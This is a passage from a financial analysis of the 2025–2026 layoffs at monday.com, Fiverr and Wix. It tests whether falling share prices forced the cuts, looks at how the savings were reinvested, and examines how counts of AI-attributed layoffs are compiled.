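| Adjusted operating profit | 92 | 122 | +30 |

Planned costs fell by $40 million, about 90% of the most the layoffs could have saved. So compared with its May plan, the company left itself very little to reinvest in 2026.

The May plan might overstate what monday.com would have spent. It implied that costs would be 10% higher in the second half than in the first, although the company expected to keep headcount flat. Salaries alone could hardly explain that increase. Management had either planned a lot of new spending or, more likely, left a generous margin for error, in which case some of the $40 million was never going to be spent.

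The August forecast looks more favorable to the founders when compared with actual spending. Costs in the first half were $606 million, and management forecast a $26 million increase in the second half, with a fifth fewer employees. If the layoffs saved $44 million, that left room for about $70 million of new spending and price rises. In August, it was still possible to believe that the company would reinvest the savings.

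### What happened in the third quarter

In the results of 9 November, adjusted operating profit was $89.35 million, 53% more than analysts had expected, according to StockStory.

| $ million | Second quarter | Third quarter, forecast | Third quarter, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 364.6 | 369 | 377.5 |
| Adjusted costs | 303.5 | 311 | 288.1 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 61.1 | 58 | 89.4 |
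| Adjusted operating margin | 17% | 16% | 23.7% |

In August, 40 days into the third quarter, management forecast that costs would rise by about $7 million from the second quarter, even after the layoffs. Costs instead fell by $15 million, so the company spent $23 million less than forecast.

Some of that gap between forecast and actual profit reflected the company's usual caution. Second-quarter profit also beat the forecast, by $14 million, but about $10 million of that came from higher revenue and only $4–5 million from lower costs. In the third quarter, higher revenue contributed $8.5 million and lower costs the other $23 million. Unless management had become far more cautious, its third-quarter forecast included spending that did not happen.

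Operating profit under standard accounting rules also rose, so monday.com did not produce the improvement by leaving more costs out of its adjusted figure. StockStory put the third-quarter operating margin under those rules at 8.3%, which works out to a profit of about $31 million, after a small loss in the second quarter. Share-based pay and restructuring charges accounted for the difference between the two profit measures, which was about $63 million in the second quarter and $58 million in the third.

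### Reinvestment before the layoffs

Monday.com was already moving money from one part of the company to another in the first half. On an adjusted basis, it spent less on sales and marketing and more on almost everything else.

| $ million | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 78.4 | 83.0 | +4.6 |
| Running and supporting the software | 37.1 | 40.4 | +3.3 |
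| Administration | 28.6 | 30.7 | +2.1 |
| Sales and marketing | 158.2 | 149.4 | −8.7 |
| Total | 302.2 | 303.5 | +1.3 |

The fall in sales and marketing costs was not just seasonal, since they had risen by about $3 million between the first two quarters of 2025. The company spent the money elsewhere, and total spending hardly changed. However, part of the increase in research spending came from the strong shekel rather than more research.

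If monday.com had reinvested the savings from the layoffs in the same way, it would have spent less on salaries and more on AI, but its total costs would have stayed near $303 million in the third quarter. A fall of $15 million means that the company left much of the savings unspent.

### The fourth-quarter forecast

Monday.com forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $380–382 million. The midpoint is only $3.5 million above third-quarter revenue, whereas revenue had grown by about $13 million in each of the previous two quarters. The company often beats its forecasts, but even beating this midpoint by $10 million would only keep dollar growth at about its recent pace.

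According to EconoTimes, monday.com said its outlook reflected investment in selling to large customers, product development and AI, along with near-term difficulties from the change in strategy. Investment is an odd reason for a low revenue forecast, because spending more on engineers or AI raises costs but does not reduce sales unless it takes people or attention away from something that was selling. That may have happened at monday.com, which was giving small customers less priority.

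Large customers had not yet made up for it. In the third quarter, the number paying more than $50,000 a year grew by 204, compared with 287 in the second. StockStory considered this about in line with the previous year's pace, so it is a sign of neither trouble nor an early return on extra investment.

Habib-Valdhorn reported in Globes that monday.com had also raised its forecast for the year. The company had little choice on profit, because it had earned $199.5 million in nine months, more than it had expected in May for all of 2026. Keeping August's profit forecast of $232 million would have implied earning only about $33 million in the fourth quarter, a little over a third of what it had earned in the third.

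The full-year results depend mostly on whether spending rises again. The next table shows fourth-quarter results at three levels of cost, assuming revenue of $381 million.

| Fourth-quarter costs | Fourth-quarter profit | Profit for 2026 | Margin for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $288 million, as in the third quarter | $93 million | $292 million | 19.8% |
| $304 million, as in the second quarter | $77 million | $277 million | 18.8% |
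| $321 million, as implied by the August forecast | $60 million | $259 million | 17.6% |

Monday.com would spend about as much in the second half of the year as in the first only if it raised its quarterly costs by $33 million, or 11%, in three months, to $321 million. Even then, its profit for the year would exceed the May forecast by $71 million, more than the layoffs could have saved by December.

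### How much did monday.com reinvest?

Between 22 July and the end of September, the layoffs could have saved at most about $19 million. Costs fell by $15 million from the previous quarter. If nothing else had changed, monday.com would have reinvested no more than $4 million, or about a fifth of the savings, and kept the rest as profit. Glazer had promised to reinvest most of the savings and keep a smaller part as profit.

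If employees had an average of one month's notice, the layoffs would have saved only about $11 million in the quarter. Costs would then have fallen by more than the layoffs saved, so there would be no sign of net reinvestment.

This estimate relies on the assumption that other costs stayed the same, which may not hold. Monday.com was managing its online advertising cautiously and had already reduced its sales and marketing costs in the second quarter. If it cut them by another $10 million in the third, it could have put up to $14 million into AI and new staff while total costs fell by the same $15 million. In that case, the company did reinvest most of what it saved on salaries, but kept a similar amount from cuts to advertising. Shareholders would see the same profit either way. Changes in the shekel's value could also have raised or lowered costs.

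Timing is a better defence, because the company had only ten weeks between the announcement and the end of the quarter. Dismissing people lowers costs within a month or two, while finding an experienced AI engineer can take much longer, so profit would rise for a while even if management meant to spend all the savings. That would explain why costs were so far below the August forecast, but not why management had already planned for a higher second-half profit in that forecast.

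Monday.com could keep its promise to reinvest the savings and still report a wider margin in 2027. Analysts expect revenue to grow by about 14.5%, or some $214 million. If it does, then starting from the middle row of the table, the company could raise its costs by about $170 million without lowering its margin. That would cover the whole $100 million, and the margin would widen if the company slightly limited its other cost increases. But costs normally rise as a company grows, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish the promised reinvestment from ordinary pay rises and larger AI bills.

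Monday.com approved its new share repurchases in the same month as these results, so a lack of money did not hold back the reinvestment. Zinman's statement that higher margins were "not the purpose" may still be true, but the company forecast them from the first day, and by November they were by far the largest visible effect of the layoffs on its accounts.

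## What do the layoffs at Wix and Fiverr show?

Globes' headline also covered Wix and Fiverr, so their layoffs can help test its claim. Neither company was about to run out of cash, but Wix fits the claim best. It was losing money, its debts exceeded its cash, and its chief executive told staff there was no other choice. Fiverr fits poorly because most of the fall in its share price came about three years before it cut a third of its staff.

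### Fiverr's cut in September 2025

Fiverr is an Israeli company that runs an online marketplace where businesses hire freelancers for tasks such as design, programming and marketing. On 15 September 2025 its founder and chief executive, Micha Kaufman, announced about 250 layoffs. CTech's *Fiverr cuts 250 jobs as CEO declares shift to AI-first strategy* put this at roughly 25% of the staff, while Globes' *Fiverr to lay off 30% of workforce* (2025) put it at 30%. The layoffs equalled about a third of the 762 employees Fiverr had at the end of 2024. The 30% figure is plausible if the company had hired a little during 2025, but 25% would require a staff of 1,000.

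Kaufman gave AI as the reason. He wanted an "AI-first company" with far fewer layers of management and a smaller team of much more productive people, according to Engadget's *Fiverr is laying off 250 employees to become an 'AI-first company'* (2025). Mann and Zinman later described a similarly flat structure. But they denied expecting fewer people to do the same amount of work, and Kaufman had proposed something close to that.

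Fiverr also confirmed its forecasts that day and said it expected to reach its target of a 25% adjusted EBITDA margin in 2026, a year earlier than planned, Globes reported. (Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation, share-based pay and some one-off costs.) Monday.com similarly announced its layoffs together with a higher margin forecast ten months later.

Fiverr (2025) reported revenue of $107.9 million in the quarter of the layoffs, up 8.3%. All of the growth came from services that Fiverr sells alongside the marketplace, such as advertising and subscriptions for freelancers. Marketplace revenue fell 2.0%. The marketplace had 11.7% fewer active buyers than a year earlier, and although average spending per buyer rose 11.7%, total spending fell by about 1%. Fiverr was already losing customers, which investors only feared would happen at monday.com.

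Fiverr had plenty of cash. At the end of September 2025 it held about $751 million in cash, securities and bank deposits, against $460 million of convertible notes, which are debt that lenders can exchange for shares. It had listed the notes as short-term debt at the end of 2024, so they were probably due before the end of 2025. Repaying them would have left $291 million, and the business was generating $29 million a quarter. Fiverr also spent $22.5 million buying back its own shares in the July–September quarter.

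Whether Fiverr's shares had fallen by more than 50% depends on the starting point. They traded above $300 in early 2021 and had lost about nine-tenths of that by the end of 2022. They changed much less over the next few years, and had fallen by roughly a quarter in 2025 when Kaufman announced the layoffs. The headline is correct about the order of events, but if such a fall had left Fiverr with few options, the company should have made its deepest cut in 2022 or 2023. The loss of buyers, a more recent cause, and Kaufman's own explanation both fit the timing better than the share price does.

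The layoffs did not protect Fiverr's sales or its shares. Fiverr reported that revenue rose 10.1% in 2025, but Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026) reports that the company lowered its forecasts in July 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $90.9 million, 16% less than a year earlier, though above the July forecast. Management expected changes in online search to reduce the number of visitors to the marketplace into 2027, according to Edgeman's *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). Monday.com had a milder version of the same problem among its small customers.

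Fiverr's shares dropped to $8.37 in after-hours trading on 30 October 2026, valuing the company at about $300.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fiverr Stock Drops 6.7% After Hours, Slipping to $8.37* (2026). The share price was well under half what it had been at the time of the layoffs. The company's value was close to the $291 million that Fiverr would have had left after repaying its notes a year earlier. Unless Fiverr had since spent much of that money, investors were valuing the business itself at almost nothing.

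### Wix's cut in May 2026

Avishai Abrahami, the chief executive of Wix, told employees in a letter on 28 May 2026 that the website-building company would cut about 20% of its staff, or roughly 1,000 people. CTech's *Wix confirms 20% layoffs as CEO warns of AI era reset* quoted much of the letter. Abrahami gave two reasons, the rise of the shekel and a change in how companies work because of AI. He wanted fewer layers of management so that people could make decisions faster, and he acknowledged that this meant fewer people. He wrote that without the change Wix would be failing its users, shareholders and employees. Zinman did not give shareholders' interests as a reason for Monday.com's layoffs in July.

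Exchange-rate and staffing figures support the currency argument. HRD's *Wix axes 20% of its workforce as AI layoffs reshape global tech* (2026) reports that the shekel gained about 14% against the dollar in 2025 and another 7% in the first five months of 2026, and that more than 60% of Wix's 5,277 employees earned shekels. Together, these gains made a shekel salary about 22% more expensive in dollars. If Wix paid its Israeli and foreign staff about the same, its payroll cost about 13% more than it would have at the exchange rate at the start of 2025.

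Wix said in June that its reorganisation would save $150 million a year, Habib-Valdhorn reported in Globes. That is about $150,000 for each job cut. At that cost per employee, the stronger shekel had added roughly $90 million a year to Wix's payroll, about three-fifths of the expected saving. The currency's rise was a serious expense for Wix, but monday.com, which had 55% of its staff in Israel, did not give the shekel as a reason for its layoffs.

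Another explanation was that Wix had too many employees. CTech's *Wix's historic cuts could become a turning point for Israeli high-tech* said the company was widely seen as relatively bloated. Wix's annualized first-quarter revenue was about $410,000 per employee, compared with about $440,000 at monday.com. That gap is too small to show that Wix was unusually overstaffed compared with monday.com.

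By November 2025, Wix's shares had fallen about 50% for the year, and CTech put the company's value at less than $6 billion. The shares lost nearly another 50% between January and late May 2026. Their worst day came two weeks before the layoffs, when they fell 27% after Wix reported a first-quarter loss of $57.5 million, according to CTech's *Wix shares plunge 27% as company returns to losses despite AI push* (2026). Wix was not yet discussing layoffs publicly, though it must have been planning them by then or very soon afterwards.

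Wix's revenue was still growing by 14%. Much of that growth came from Base44, which Wix bought in 2025 and which lets people create software by describing it in ordinary language. Base44's annual recurring revenue (ARR) rose from a few million dollars to about $150 million in a year. Wix's total ARR rose 15%, or about $256 million, to $1.96 billion at the end of June, according to Ynet's *Wix beats expectations as AI platform Base44 drives 15% revenue growth* (2026). If that total includes Base44, more than half of the increase came from it, and the ARR of the rest of Wix grew by only 6% or 7%.

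At the start of 2026, Base44's sales barely covered the cost of providing the service, which was mostly computing, and Wix was also spending heavily to advertise it, including on a Super Bowl commercial. Wix had the kind of fast-growing AI product that monday.com hoped to build, but the product initially increased Wix's losses.

### How Wix came to owe more than it held

Wix's balance sheet was much weaker than monday.com's by the time it cut jobs, mainly because it had spent $1.6 billion buying back about 30% of its own shares. It completed the purchase in early April, two months before the layoffs, paying $92 a share with its own cash and a $500 million credit line.

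| Wix, $ billion | End of March | End of June |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | about 2.0 | 0.96 |
| Debt | about 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Cash minus debt | about +0.9 | −0.67 |

Wix's share repurchase accounts for almost the whole change. It cost more than the layoffs would save in ten years, and the share price later fell to a low of about $40, according to Globes' *Analysts see Wix recovery continuing* (2026). At that price, the repurchased shares were worth about $700 million.

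Wix could still pay its bills, with $960.9 million in cash and second-quarter free cash flow of $52.6 million even after severance payments. But it had less room than before to absorb losses, a strong shekel and Base44's advertising costs together. Abrahami's claim that he had "no other choice" is more credible after the repurchase than it would have been in March, when Wix could have kept the staff and bought fewer shares.

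### What Wix did with the savings

On 8 June, in its first news after the layoffs, Wix lowered its revenue forecast because of the layoffs and slower growth among the agencies and other partners that build websites with its tools. The shares fell to their lowest price in more than nine years, Habib-Valdhorn reported. Wix would have lost money in the second quarter even without the layoffs, which accounted for $27.1 million of its $76.4 million loss, according to Globes' *After the upsets, Wix beats analysts on revenue and earnings* (2026).

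Wix then spent more on growth. Its sales and marketing costs in the second quarter were $173.1 million, about $69 million (67%) more than a year earlier, although much of the increase began before the job cuts. Wix's new in-house AI model was reducing Base44's computing costs, and the company planned to spend much of that saving on more advertising, according to CTech's *Wix's Base44 bet comes at a price as losses widen* (2026).

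EconoTimes' *Wix Trims 2026 Free Cash Flow Margin Outlook to Near 16%* (2026) reported that in November Wix lowered its forecast for the 2026 free cash flow margin from the high teens to about 16% of revenue because it was spending more to sell Base44. The forecast excludes restructuring costs, so severance did not cause the change.

Zinman promised to reinvest most of monday.com's savings from the layoffs, but the company's profit margin jumped. Wix cut the same proportion of its staff, and its margin forecast fell because it was spending the money on its AI product. Wix could advertise a product that was already selling well, while monday.com's agents had been on sale for only about eleven weeks when it announced its layoffs. Even so, a company can spend such savings within two quarters if it wants to.

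*Wix's golden egg proves itself* (Habib-Valdhorn, 2026; title translated from Hebrew) reports that Base44 kept growing and was close to $250 million in ARR by November. Wix's third-quarter revenue rose 13%. By 21 October its shares had recovered to about $77, still 26% below their price at the start of the year but nearly 50% above their price on the day of the layoffs. Software shares in general had also recovered, so the layoffs explain only part of the rise.

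### Abrahami's doubts about AI

Abrahami cut a fifth of his staff partly because of AI, but he doubts AI can do most of their work. On the American podcast 20VC, he said he would be happy if, in three years, Wix and Base44 had 1,000 employees each and AI agents did everything else, but he was not sure this was possible. "We all give too much credit to AI and what it can do," he said, according to Globes. Wix had about 4,300 employees in the summer, so his ideal would mean cutting more than half of them.

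His two positions are compatible. In the letter, he argues that AI changes how a company should organise itself, and that the staff shrinks mainly because there are fewer layers. Zinman gave a similar explanation in July. Abrahami may have influenced him as a monday.com director, or executives in the same industry may just have been reading and hearing the same things.

His seat on the board is relevant to the claim that monday.com cut jobs to please investors. By July he had seen his own company lay off a fifth of its staff and its shares then fall to a nine-year low. Its lowered revenue forecast probably caused the fall, but the example still gave monday.com's board little reason to expect layoffs to raise the share price. The directors could have drawn a narrower lesson, to announce layoffs without lowering the revenue forecast, as monday.com did in July.

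### Did falling shares leave the three companies with few options?

The figures below are for the quarter of the layoffs at Fiverr and Wix and for the last full quarter before them at monday.com.

| | Fiverr | Wix | monday.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 15 September 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 22 July 2026 |
| Jobs cut | 250 (about 30%) | about 1,000 (20%) | about 620 (20%) |
| Main reason given | AI | AI and the shekel | Reorganisation to sell AI |
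| Share price before the cut | Down over 90% from 2021 peak, but about a quarter in 2025 | Down nearly 50% in 2026, after halving in 2025 | Down 50% in 2026, after halving in late 2025 |
| Revenue growth | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Cash and investments | $751 million | $961 million | $1,073 million |
| Loans, bonds and notes | $460 million | $1,630 million | none |
| Free cash flow in the quarter | $29 million | $53 million | $52 million |
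| Recent share repurchases | $23 million | $1,600 million | $735 million |
| Revenue growth, third quarter of 2026 | −16% | 13% | 19% |

At Monday.com, Wix and Fiverr, the share price fell before the layoffs. The delay ranged from a few weeks to several years, depending on which fall one counts. None of the companies needed the savings to pay its debts that year, and all three were buying back their own shares shortly before or around the time of the layoffs.

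The strongest evidence against "limited options" is what Wix and monday.com did after their shares first halved. In November 2025, monday.com forecast that it would increase its staff by close to 20% the following year, although its shares were already 49% below their February price. In May 2026, after the shares had lost about three-quarters of their value, it planned to keep headcount flat. Wix's shares had also halved by November 2025, yet its workforce shrank by only 63 people in the first quarter of 2026. Both companies therefore chose alternatives to large layoffs for at least six months after their shares had fallen by about 50%.

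They largely chose share repurchases. Wix announced its layoffs less than two months after completing its $1.6 billion repurchase, and monday.com announced its own about three weeks after using up its $870 million programme. Neither repurchase had stopped the shares from falling. This suggests a better version of Globes' claim, which is that a low share price does not force layoffs, but managers become more willing to cut costs after repurchases fail. However, two companies that share a director are not much evidence for a general rule, and Fiverr does not follow the pattern.

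Companies have also turned to large layoffs without their shares falling by more than 50%. Amdocs planned to lay off 3,000 people, and its shares had fallen by only a little over a third by late July. Salesforce, which Globes' own Hebrew article counted among the companies making AI layoffs, had seen its shares fall by only 16% as of early November.

Globes' examples also can't show how often such a fall leads to layoffs. The newspaper chose companies that had already laid people off, so its sample leaves out any company whose shares halved but that kept its staff. A fair test would take every software company whose shares fell by more than 50% and count how many made large cuts. If many had not, the claim that such a fall leads to layoffs would fail, even though layoffs followed the fall at the three Israeli companies.

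### What counts of AI layoffs measure

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. The count relies on the reasons employers gave, so it cannot show how many of those people AI replaced or how many would have lost their jobs anyway.

Globes cited a TechCrunch count of 165,000 people laid off in the first half of 2026. That total is smaller, but the rate, 27,500 a month, is much higher. AI layoffs may have become more common by 2026, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the two counts measure different things. TechCrunch's figure probably covers all layoffs at technology companies, whatever the reason. If so, it shows how many people the industry dismissed, but not how far AI was responsible.

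The three Israeli companies together cut about 1,870 jobs, but the number attributed to AI depends on the counting rule. Counting only layoffs for which AI was the sole stated reason gives 250, all at Fiverr, and excludes Wix because Abrahami also blamed the shekel. Counting any layoff in which the company mentioned AI adds Wix's 1,000, for a total of 1,250. Monday.com's 620 could be included or left out, since Zinman said the company was reorganising around AI but denied that AI was replacing people. Including them brings the total to 1,870.

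Counts of layoffs attributed to AI can be too high because AI is a more attractive explanation than weak sales or overstaffing. Investors may see a chief executive who blames AI as forward-looking rather than as careless for hiring too many people. The counts can also be too low, because a company that charges by the seat may avoid giving AI as the reason and because they exclude jobs that a company never creates, such as those monday.com dropped from its hiring plans.

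Surveys can capture some of what layoff counts miss. The Israel Innovation Authority's survey, for example, found that AI was influencing hiring more than layoffs. But surveys still depend on what managers say. Better evidence would come from comparing similar jobs at companies that did and did not adopt AI tools, to see whether the adopters needed fewer people for the same output. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Businesses buy some of these services on Fiverr, so AI may have reduced the company's sales as well as its need for staff. A count based on Kaufman's letter would record 250 layoffs without distinguishing between the two effects.
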